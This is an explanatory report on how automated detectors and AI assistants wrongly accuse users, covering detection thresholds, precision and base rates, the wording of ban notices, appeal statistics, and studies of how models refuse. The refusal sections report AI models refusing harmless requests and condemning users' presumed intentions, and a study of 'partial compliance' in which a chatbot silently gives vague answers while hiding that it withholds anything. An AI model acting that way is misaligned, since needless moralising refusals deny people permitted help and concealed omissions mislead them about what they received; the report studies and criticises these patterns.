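# When AI systems wrongly accuse users of misconduct

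## How a detector's score becomes an accusation

In late November 2026 Google disabled an account belonging to the software developer Noah Dunnagan, saying it "might have been created by a computer program or a bot" (Ammon News, *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*). Dunnagan had created the account a few years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Google restored it within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part" (Sharma, *A Google account ban just went viral*, 2026).

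Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, publish rules about what people may do with them, as do social networks and email providers. Too much passes through these services for staff to read, so the companies rely on detectors, which are automated systems that flag content or accounts as likely breaches. A detector can be anything from a simple rule to a language model. A flag is not yet a finding that somebody broke a rule, although companies often treat it as one. A flag on someone who broke no rule is a false positive. The company may then send that person a notice of a warning, removal, restriction or closure. Whether the notice accuses them of misconduct depends a good deal on its wording.

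### From message to notice

In a hypothetical case, a retired teacher gets an email supposedly from her bank. She doubts it, so she pastes it into an AI assistant and asks whether it is genuine. The company behind the assistant runs a fraud detector trained on thousands of scam emails, and the pasted text closely resembles them.

Most detectors return a score, usually a number between 0 and 1. Say the teacher's message gets 0.83. The company chooses a threshold, and its system acts on scores above it. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype social media feed in which a detector scores every uploaded picture. A picture that scores 0.5 or higher counts as AI-made, and if the uploader has not declared any use of AI, the label "Possible AI Involvement" appears on the post. A higher threshold would mislabel fewer genuine photographs but miss more synthetic ones. No threshold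 is neutral, and the right one depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed violation.

Some detectors give no graded score. In hash matching, a company computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Some cases begin with a person instead of a detector. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of cases, the company's own detection and reports from users.

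If the fraud detector's threshold is 0.8, the teacher's message is over it. The mildest possible result is a refusal. The model usually writes the refusal itself, for that particular request. It may do so without a separate detector, because it was trained to decline similar requests. In other systems, a detector cuts off the reply and the user sees a sentence that the company's staff wrote in advance. A company can also act without telling the user. In June 2026, after users objected, Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026).

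Besides refusing a request, a company can act against the user's account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warning users and suspending or terminating their access, and reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. No staff could write that many notices individually, so a notice is almost certainly a template that the company drafted once, perhaps with a slot for the name of the rule. The employee who wrote the sentence never saw the teacher's message, and the wording did not come from the detector that processed her message.

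Dunnagan's case seems to show what can go wrong in that gap. According to TechSpot's summary, Google later explained that its systems had detected unusual signals that could indicate a hijacked account or other abuse. The owner of a hijacked account is a victim, but the message Dunnagan received was about an account that a bot had made. A flag covering many kinds of suspicious activity may have triggered a template written for one kind of offender.

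The most serious step is a report to the authorities. US companies send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that works with the police. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which ties a file to an image that somebody has already identified. Another 2,018 came from a machine-learning classifier, which estimates whether an image is abuse material and can flag images that nobody has identified before. Because the report goes to a third party, the person it concerns may have no chance to correct it.

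### How much a flag proves

People tend to confuse three quantities that bear on whether a flagged person did what the flag implies. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. The base rate is how common real violations are among everything the detector checks. Precision is the one that matters to the accused, and nobody can calculate it from the false positive rate without knowing the base rate.

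An invented service shows why. It has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 1,000 breaks a certain rule. That makes 10,000 violators and 9,990,000 innocent people. The detector flags 99% of the violators. Everything else depends on how often it flags the innocent:

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,900 | 999 |
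| All flags | 109,800 | 10,899 |
| Precision | 9% | 91% |

With 999 innocent people for every violator, a detector that catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people will flag about ten innocent people for each violator it catches. About ten out of every eleven people who get a notice will therefore have done nothing wrong.

The company could truthfully advertise this detector as 99% accurate, because it classifies 9,900 violators and 9,890,100 innocent users correctly, which is 99% of the 10 million. But a detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate, because it would be right about all the innocent users. Accuracy over the whole population mostly measures how many people the system rightly left alone, a group that excludes anyone who received a notice.

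In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of violators flagged and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Odds make this easier to see. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is a violator are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, which is 99 in the left-hand column, giving about 1 to 10. In the right-hand column the multiplier is 9,900, and the odds become roughly 10 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If 1 user in 10 broke the rule, the detector with the 1% rate would reach a precision of 92% with no change to its software.

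This is why a detector can look more reliable in a test than it would be in use. LeeYouk tested the image detector on 400 pictures, half of them wholly or partly AI-made. It flagged 54% of the AI pictures and 4.5% of the genuine ones, so 92.3% of its flags were correct. At the same two rates, only 57% of flags would be correct in a feed where 1 picture in 10 involves AI, and about 1% where 1 in 1,000 does. Real feeds in 2026 surely hold far more AI imagery than 1 in 1,000, but that rate may be much too high for rarer offences, such as planning a violent attack.

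Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes numbers of both kinds. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the share of all content removed by mistake as below 0.1%. In a passage quoted by Social Media Today, the same report gives the precision of those removals as above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Someone about to post a picture on Instagram therefore runs a very small risk of wrongful removal, but once Instagram has taken a picture down, the chance that the removal was wrong may be as much as 13% on average. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines the raw count of mistakes as the total number of harmless items that the company's systems or human reviewers wrongly remove. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent with the quarter before, except that the number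 of false positives had more than doubled.

A detector may check the same person thousands of times, but the arithmetic so far assumes only one check. In *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematics lecturer at Manchester, supposed that a detector of AI writing had a false positive rate of 1% and that an honest student handed in 70 essays over a degree. The chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or 50.5%. If an AI assistant checks every message with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the chance is about the same for anyone who sends 7,000 messages, which a heavy user could do in a year.

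The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they probably aren't. Someone whose work or prose style happens to resemble a violation will trigger the detector repeatedly, while most people never will. Ardito notes that a low overall error rate can hide a high one for some groups of writers. Errors also come in batches. A single bug may have caused about 8,200 mistaken bans on the chat platform Discord, as Washenko reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (2026). So a second or third flag on the same account is weaker evidence than it seems, because whatever caused the first mistake may well have caused the others.

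The teacher's score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that she broke the rule only if the detector is calibrated, so that about 83% of the messages with that score are violations. A detector calibrated in the laboratory can lose its calibration when it is used on the public. Suppose engineers calibrate one on a test set in which half the messages are violations. In that set, a score of 0.9 means nine violations for each innocent message. On the invented service, innocent users outnumber violators by 999 to 1, so the ratio becomes nine to 999, and the same score means a chance of just under 1%. A company that printed "90% confident" in its notice would overstate the chance of a violation about a hundredfold. People notice such numbers. One viewer in LeeYouk's study admitted to not knowing how the detection methods worked, then added, "It does appear very confident though."

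### Four claims a notice can make

A company that has only a flag to go on still has to write something. It can make any of four claims, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. Our system flagged this.
2. This content breaks a rule.
3. You broke a rule.
4. You meant to.

"Our system flagged your message as possible fraud" is a statement about the company's own software. It is true of the teacher's message and stays true after everyone agrees that the detector was wrong.

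"Your message breaks our rule against fraud" is true only if the company has correctly read the message and applied the rule. It is false for the teacher, because pasting in a scam email to ask whether it is a scam breaks no rule. "You broke our rule against fraud" also blames the account holder. That can be wrong even when the content is a violation, since a thief, a teenager or a colleague may have been using the account. "You tried to use our service to defraud people" adds a claim about intent. A fraud detector works on text, and the text of a scam email is the same whether the user wants to send it or avoid falling for it.

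On the invented service with the 1% rate, the company could truthfully tell all 109,800 flagged people, "our system flagged this." If it told them "you broke a rule" instead, that would be false for 99,900 of them. With the much better detector, it would still be false for 999 people. "You meant to" would be false for even more, because some of the real violators will not have known the rule.

A company can state a violation as fact while hedging the evidence for it. In its notice to Dunnagan, as Ammon News reports it, Google had judged the account to "violate Google's policies", but said only that a bot "might" have created it. If Google was unsure whether a bot had created the account, it had no grounds to be sure that the account broke the rule against bots.

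A claim can also become stronger after the notice is sent. The label in LeeYouk's feed, "Possible AI Involvement", is close to the weakest claim, and a reader who clicks through finds the detector's confidence and measured accuracy. But the feed also gives every creator a public profile, where red markers show the posts that the detector flagged and the creator had not declared. A row of red markers looks like a record of concealment, which is a false charge against a photographer whose genuine pictures the detector flagged, even if each label was defensible.

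The wording of a notice affects how an innocent user can respond. A teacher who is told "our system flagged this" can reply that the system was wrong, whereas "you tried to defraud people" forces her to argue about her own character with a company that has never read her message. Careful wording does not make a closure fair, however. A company that closes an account on a flag alone has in practice treated the flag as proof, and the person who lost the account will hear "our system flagged this" as "you are guilty". A company that starts with the weakest claim can still make a stronger one later. If an employee reads the conversation and finds a violation, the company can write that the content breaks a rule, and if the sign-in records also point to the account's owner, it has grounds for "you".

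### Why reversal rates mislead

Outsiders can rarely check precision. They are more likely to see a count of appeals and, from it, the reversal rate, which is the share of appeals that end with the company undoing what it did. This can differ from the share of accusations that were wrong, because it covers only the accusations that users appealed.

Suppose a company closes 1,000,000 accounts in a year, 50,000 of the people affected appeal, and the company reverses 2,000 closures. The reversal rate on appeal is 4%, and the reversals make up 0.2% of all closures. The error rate is the share of the million people who were innocent. Neither figure measures it, and it can't be calculated from the appeals.

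The error rate could be far below 4%. If the company wrongly closed only 2,500 accounts, the rate would be 0.25%. Innocent people have the most reason to complain, so 2,000 of them might appeal and win, while 48,000 violators appeal and lose. The error rate could also be far above 4%. If 100,000 closures were wrong, it would be 10%. Most of those people might open an account elsewhere or never see the email, leaving only 5,000 who appeal. Reviewers working quickly from the same evidence that misled the detector might then reverse just 2,000 of those 5,000 cases. In both scenarios, outsiders would see 50,000 appeals and 2,000 reversals, a reversal rate of 4%.

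Real figures have the same ambiguity. For July to December 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, which is 4.2% of appeals and 0.14% of bans. For January to June 2026, the company counted 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or 10.6% of appeals and 0.37% of bans. The reversal rate more than doubled, which might mean that the detectors had got worse, but might equally mean that the reviewers had become more careful or that the bans were falling on different people. The last is quite possible, since Anthropic had counted only 1.45 million bans in the previous half-year. The bans also have different causes. Anthropic's help page lists both repeated violations of the usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported country as reasons for a ban, and a mistake about where somebody lives differs from a false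 charge of fraud.

The way people must appeal also affects the count. Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so the figures leave out anyone who has lost the password. Dunnagan got his account back after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. But Sharma notes that most people in that position have only the appeal form.

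To measure its error rate, a company has to review cases whether or not anyone complained. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of enforcement actions as right or wrong, sometimes with two people per case and a third to break ties, and publishes the result with a 95% range. Meta concedes that labellers make mistakes, and a labeller who has only the information the detector had may repeat its error. But the method is cheap and doesn't depend on appeals. If the company with the million closures drew 1,000 of them at random and careful reviewers found 60 to be wrong, it could estimate its error rate at about 6%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

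## What assistants say when they decline a request

A company can fix a badly worded template more easily than a badly worded refusal, because the model writes most refusals on the spot and the company can influence their wording only through training and instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how they want their models to behave, including what to say when they decline a request.

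### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should refuse when users state an illegal purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. The model may mention the legal consequences or suggest an alternative, but it should not judge or shame anyone for asking. When the purpose is unclear, it should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask people what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse.

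Two of the examples involve the same calculation. One user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with calculating quantities for explosives." Another user asks only, "What is the volume of a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter?" The approved reply gives the answer, 4π/3 or about 4.2 cubic metres, and adds a short safety note. OpenAI considers it a violation to refuse the second user or to ask whether they intend to build the bomb. It doesn't explain the ban on asking, but the reason is probably that someone planning an attack will lie, so the question stops hardly anyone and makes everyone else feel suspected.

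The first user has more or less confessed, but the approved refusal mentions only the calculation. It makes none of the four claims a notice can make, which range from "our system flagged this" to "you meant to".

OpenAI also sorts refusals by tone. If a user wants a graphic sex scene, "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" is acceptable, but "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" might sound judgmental. The second reply expresses distaste for the task instead of just describing it. In another example, the refusal implies a false accusation. A user asks for help with content that makes a competitor look bad, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with spreading negative or false information," although the user never asked for anything false. In the approved reply, the model offers to describe the strengths of the user's own product, which may be all the user wanted.

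The retired teacher who pastes in a scam email should get help under these rules. OpenAI wants the model to analyse or classify text that users supply, even text it would refuse to write.

These rules and examples come from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI says it will keep updating the document in response to feedback.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic writes mainly for the model, Askell and Carlsmith count it as a failing when Claude needlessly assumes or cites bad intent. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it must tell the person it isn't helping so that they can look elsewhere. They also warn that if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this helped nobody, Claude might generalise and come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A habit of lecturing people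 could presumably generalise in the same way.

The two companies differ somewhat on giving reasons for a refusal. OpenAI prefers what it calls a safe completion, in which the model briefly explains why it can't answer in full and then gives whatever help it safely can. It reserves the bare "Sorry, I can't help with" for cases such as when a user states a criminal purpose. Neither company wants the model to speculate about the user. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully match the document.

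### How models refuse

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals using the concept of "face" from the study of politeness. A person's face is the self-image they claim in front of others. It includes positive face, the wish to have that image valued, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. Any refusal threatens both, since it rejects what someone hoped for and blocks what they meant to do. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, a hedge or an excuse, which often damages their own face somewhat, whereas criticising the request damages the other person's.

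The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, then tested four of those models again in a mode that reasons before answering. They sorted each reply first by whether the model did what the user asked, then by the main reason it gave for declining, and then by the wording around the refusal. GPT-5.5 did most of the sorting, after two researchers checked its labels against their own on 100 replies. Of the 3,200 replies, 77% were refusals and 21% complied in whole or in part. In most of the rest, a safety filter blocked the model before it could say anything.

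The reasons fell into four groups:

| Reason given | Sample wording | Where responsibility falls | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | Unstated | 23% |
| Inability | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." | The model's limits | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." | The company's rules | 6% |
| Ethics | "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone." | The request | 70% |

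Li and colleagues interpret a refusal on ethical grounds as blaming the user's request, with the model presenting the judgment as its own. Such a refusal still falls short of an accusation. In the sample in the last row, the model objects to a kind of content but doesn't comment on why anyone wanted it.

A feature that the researchers call negative stance comes closer. A refusal has it if the model describes the request, or the intention behind it, as wrong. Remarking that a request involves sexually explicit content does not count, but calling the request inappropriate for that reason does. In 13 of the 16 models, between 55% and 91% of refusals had a negative stance. The figures for seven models show how much the style varies:

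| Model | Gives an ethical reason | Calls the request wrong | Apologises | Gives other help instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 94% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 78% | 0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 4% | 67% |

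GPT-4o, the oldest of OpenAI's models here, nearly always wrote some version of "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," which is unhelpful but accuses nobody. OpenAI's later models explain more and offer more, as the company wanted, but against its wishes they also pass judgment far more often. Apologies have almost disappeared from both companies' refusals, falling from more than 90% in models released in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026. One of the Qwen models from China still apologised in 61% of its refusals.

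None of the 16 models softened their refusals with phrases such as "I don't think I can do this", which the researchers counted as hedging. A model can firmly refuse a request while leaving open why the user made it, so the lack of hedging doesn't show that the models were certain of the user's guilt.

A refusal that expresses concern can also imply an accusation. When asked where to stab a person to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and added that anyone having thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues point out that such concern treats the request as a symptom. That may be fair for this prompt. But if a crime novelist had asked a milder version, the same advice would imply that she was dangerous or ill, and she might well find it more insulting than a plain refusal. The models were gentler about suicide and self-harm, but about 40% of those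 refusals still called the request or the intention wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

The pattern held when the researchers repeated the exercise with 13 of the models and a partly different set of prompts. They did not ask users how the refusals came across, so the threat to face is a prediction from theory.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The choice of prompts also limits the findings. Li and colleagues drew them from two existing collections, kept only those that Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, had marked as unsafe, and removed requests to make offensive text more respectful. This suits a study of how models refuse harmful requests, but it does not directly show what a person with a harmless request would read. It seems fairly safe to infer that the refusal would probably be in the same style, because a model that wrongly refuses has usually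 mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one.

Some of the older replies that the researchers used to calibrate their sorting are examples of this. Claude 3 Haiku declined to write a persuasive email in favour of atheism, saying it might be propaganda. Llama 2 declined to draft a tweet for legal abortion, saying it could not promote or glorify abortion. Another model refused to tell a story about a man who gets a woman pregnant, calling such content inappropriate or offensive. These models all date from 2023 or 2024. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model should write both the email and the tweet.

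It is hard to say how often this happens now. Li and colleagues cite two papers on refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and colleagues, 2026) found that models decline to help people get round a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on two sets of questions. One set had 45 questions that look innocent, which the models often answered when given an innocent motive. The other had 440 questions that look harmful but have a harmless explanation. The models refused these more often to begin with, and the explanation affected both whether and how they refused. Someone who asks an alarming question for a good reason is therefore at more risk of being refused than someone who hides a bad reason behind a bland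 question.

None of these studies measured everyday use, where even a very low rate of mistakes would matter. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 77% of the harmful requests, as in the test of 16 models, and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 770 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so 56% of its refusals would be mistakes. If 70% of those mistaken refusals gave an ethical reason, about 700 harmless requests would meet a moral objection. The two 1-in-1,000 rates are invented and could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. But a company that tunes the tone of its refusals only on harmful prompts will miss these mistaken objections.

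### How people take a refusal

Zheng and colleagues also recruited 480 participants in the United States. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots, producing 3,840 rated replies. The researchers supplied a motive with every question. For example, "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" came either from someone rescuing a relative's lost family messages or from someone hoping to expose another person's private conversations. The researchers used a motive only if at least five of six people had agreed on whether it was innocent or harmful.

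In half of the design, the chatbots answered questions asked with innocent motives and refused the others, as a company would hope. In the other half they did the reverse, so those participants experienced having an innocent question refused.

The replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, were of five types. A full answer gave everything. A direct refusal was a bare "I can't answer that", and an explained refusal added a reason. A redirection declined but offered something related. The last type, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information that was deliberately vague or incomplete, and never mentioned that anything was missing. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, worked out from the published regression:

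| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Of the study's measures, disturbance comes closest to feeling accused, because it asked whether participants felt bothered, hurt or distressed by how the chatbot had handled their request. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised disturbance by 1.58 points, a refusal with an explanation by 1.20, and partial compliance by only 0.26. Partial compliance also raised frustration and lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The poor results for direct refusals fit an earlier experiment by Joel Wester and colleagues, *"As an AI Language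 Model, I Cannot"* (2024). According to Li and colleagues' summary, participants in that experiment found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than replies that informed or redirected them.

The user's motive seemed to make almost no difference, explaining at most about 2% of the variation in any rating. Zheng and colleagues conclude that companies should prioritize the wording of refusals over detecting intent. But the 2% figure may understate the role of motive. The calculation held constant whether a reply matched participants' expectations, which they had judged with the motive in mind, so it could have excluded part of the motive's effect.

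In a further analysis, the researchers infer that refusals upset people with harmful motives more than people with innocent ones. I think the opposite is closer to the truth, because the analysis has a technical flaw.

In this design, the motive and the type of reply together determine a participant's group, so no regression can separate the effects of the three. Adding the published coefficients still gives an average for each combination of motive and reply. By these averages, people with an innocent motive who got a direct refusal were about 0.7 points less satisfied than people with a harmful motive who got the same reply, and rated the refusal about 1.1 points lower for ethical appropriateness. People who are wrongly refused seem to mind more, although the type of reply mattered much more than the motive.

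Partial compliance did well partly because it hides the refusal. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though it was the only one of the four responses that concealed what the chatbot was doing, because they couldn't see what it had left out. A company that followed these ratings would break Anthropic's rule that Claude must be open about not helping. It would also go against OpenAI's guidance, which ranks an honest refusal above a lie of omission and lets a model feign ignorance only in narrow cases, such as when a refusal would confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon. In the phone example, someone who gets a vague answer about deleted messages may conclude that nobody can recover them and give up, whereas someone who gets a refusal knows to ask elsewhere.

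An honest version would give the same general information and add a sentence saying that it leaves out the details. Nobody in the experiment saw a reply like that. Redirection comes closest, and its satisfaction score of 2.78 might mean that people dislike any admission of refusal or, equally, that they find a pointer to a related topic less useful than actual information.

Training may have discouraged partial answers of either kind. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance below every other type of refusal. Several scored direct refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful. The participants were also role-playing in single exchanges with nothing at stake, and a person with a real deadline or worry could react more strongly.

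### Whether to condemn the request

There is a reasonable case for a plain moral refusal. Someone who asks how to hurt another person should be told clearly that the answer is no and that rephrasing the question won't help. A bland "I can't assist with that" could be mistaken for a technical fault, even when the user has described a planned assault. Citing company policy is arguably worse, because the model then takes no responsibility for the decision. OpenAI argues that helping a user who has declared a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse it, and avoiding that endorsement may also be a reason to state an objection. The ratings lend some support too, because participants preferred refusals that gave a reason.

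But most of these benefits don't depend on condemning anybody. GPT-4o refused in explicit terms 90% of the time while almost never calling a request wrong. Declining to help is enough to avoid endorsing a plan. A model can also give a reason without judging the person. The sample explanation that Zheng and colleagues gave was that the information could enable harmful activities, which is true whoever is asking. Condemnation adds a judgment of the person's purpose, which the model has the least information about. It is unclear whether condemnation does any good when that judgment is correct. Li and colleagues suggest that people might change their behaviour, stop trusting the model or rephrase the request, but they did not test which.

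Moral language in a refusal is easiest to defend when the user has stated a harmful purpose. If the request is ambiguous, condemning the user's purpose requires guessing what it is.

Suppose the teacher has learned that her bank's email was a fake, and asks the assistant to write another one like it to show her friends. A fraudster could make the same request with the same story. A model that decided to refuse might write:

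> I can't help you scam people. Phishing is illegal and does serious harm to vulnerable victims.

"Help you scam people" gives her a purpose that she never stated, and the second sentence lectures her about the crime she is trying to prevent. The model could decline the same task like this:

> I can't write a complete scam email, because anyone could send it as is. I can mark the warning signs in the one you pasted so you can show it to your friends.

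The new version refuses just as firmly. It names the task and gives a reason based on the text, so it would still be true if she turned out to be a fraudster. She knows she won't get the email and can look for an example elsewhere. The marked-up copy is useful to someone warning her friends but of little use to a thief, so the model can offer it without first deciding which she is.

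## Account warnings and closures at OpenAI and Anthropic

A user whose account is closed can lose years of saved conversations, a paid subscription and tools that their business relies on, whereas a refusal withholds only one answer. A company can also check its evidence before it sends a notice, which a model has little chance to do before it refuses. Even so, the account notices that OpenAI's and Anthropic's users have published tend to explain less than an ordinary refusal.

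### One notice, line by line

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and more than 60 people lost access to Claude. Pato Molina, a senior executive at Belo, posted the notice on X, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes it.

The notice begins, "Our automated systems detected a high volume of signals associated with your account". In that sentence, Anthropic makes only the weakest of the four claims a notice can make. Even a high volume of signals could be weak evidence, because 60 colleagues doing similar work could set off a detector many times for the same wrong reason.

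The sentence ends with "which violate our Usage Policy". A signal can't violate a policy, so the reader will take this as an accusation against Belo, although Anthropic names no rule, message or employee. Anthropic probably knew which rule was involved, because its detectors are mainly specialised versions of Claude, and it says each one monitors for a specific type of harm.

The next sentence is "These signals were, in turn, reviewed by our team to validate our system's findings". "Validate" means "confirm", so the wording suggests that the team set out to agree with the detector, and "findings" presents flags as conclusions. Belo couldn't tell whether anybody had read the conversations or only a list of signals. The sentence also made the charge harder to dispute, because Belo now had to argue with a person's judgment as well as a machine's.

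The notice read, "As a result, we have revoked your access to Claude," but gave no duration. All 60 people lost access, although most were very unlikely to have been involved in whatever the detector had picked up. The notice ended with a link to an appeal form, but Molina wrote that the company didn't have the "faintest idea" which policy it had breached, so it had no specific accusation to answer.

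Belo got its access back after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic restored it on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. Molina reported that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive. If so, the human review mentioned in the notice had missed the mistake. A Tom's Hardware reader suggested that an employee might have asked Claude about something criminal. Belo couldn't have ruled that out, and the notice gave it no way to find out which employee it might have been.

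Anthropic has worded other notices differently. In June 2026 it emailed a customer outside the United States about "suspicious signals". According to Amir6's summary in *None-US Claude users*, the email said these indicated a possible breach of the rule on supported countries, but Anthropic had already revoked the account. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* recounts how another subscriber, whose "organization" was one person, learned of a ban in the middle of a coding session from the error message "This organization has been disabled". The message made no accusation and gave no reason for the ban.

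Anthropic can be specific when it regards the user as a victim. After criminals used malware to take over some Claude accounts, Anthropic emailed the owners to explain what had happened. It wrote, "We recently signed you out of Claude and removed the payment method", and told them to log back in and add their card again, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026), which quotes the email.

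A viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user and reported them to the authorities, which Anthropic denied, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real*. The fake notice was believable partly because Anthropic does report some users. Genuine notices also range from a full email to a bare error message, so few people would know what a real one looks like.

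### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic is more careful on its help page, *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, than it was with Belo. It says it warns users "if we believe their prompts are violating our Usage Policy", which presents the violation as its belief. For businesses that build Claude into their own products, it ties warnings to the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a business could presumably get a warning for what its customers typed.

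Users can dispute a warning by email. Banned users can download their data, but Anthropic may restrict the download depending on the violation. A wrongly banned user may therefore be unable to retrieve the conversation they need to defend themselves.

The published counts, newest first, are:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
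| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Anthropic (2025) recorded the fewest bans in the first half of 2025. Bans then roughly doubled, and in the first half of 2026 they rose almost eightfold. Appeals rose at nearly the same pace as bans, but reversals rose 25-fold. These figures don't give the error rate, but in the latest period Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. Some of those reversals may have been second chances for people who did break a rule, but mistakes are evidently routine.

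### "Cyber abuse" and child exploitation at OpenAI

OpenAI's explanations vary in how far they assume that the user has broken its rules. In *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, OpenAI says it sends warnings when activity "raises concerns regarding policy compliance" and that a warning is not a suspension. It also advises users to check that only authorised people are using the account. But it begins its help page on closures with "Account bans occur when there are violations", and then lists two reasons that need not involve misconduct: signs that somebody has hijacked the account, and failure to complete an identity check.

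OpenAI doesn't promise an explanation, writing in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. A person who missed the email and tries to log in sees a message saying they have no account "because it has been deleted or deactivated". *Oops! You do not have an account*, also from OpenAI, explains that the same message appears whether the user deleted the account or the company closed it.

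Many of the complaints on OpenAI's forum concern "cyber abuse", the company's category for hacking and related misuse. Outsiders can't check these posts, and someone who had attacked a stranger's server could write the same complaint as an innocent programmer. The posts are still useful evidence of what the notices contained, because people with different stories describe the same gaps in them.

horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, reported using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only for ordinary web pages. The warning didn't identify the activity behind it. A member of staff replied that some development work can resemble misuse and that only a manual review could find the cause, but that "detailed detection information may not always be available" even afterwards. This was a fair account of how false positives happen. It also meant that a customer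 who won the appeal might never learn what to avoid.

A cybersecurity recruiter's account may have been closed for a similar reason. According to tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter had been pasting in candidates' CVs, which were full of phrases such as "exploit development". *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* reports that OpenAI closed the account of a team building its own app after the team scanned its own systems for weaknesses. If these reports are true, the detector made the same kind of error as it did with the teacher's scam email.

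The accusation is far worse when the category is child exploitation. In March 2025, FranklyAnnoying, in *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, summed up OpenAI's automated email as "we reviewed it and you're a bad person" and called it very insulting. jungwuk, in *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, lost an account on the same accusation. The email to jungwuk referred to an earlier warning, which jungwuk could not find.

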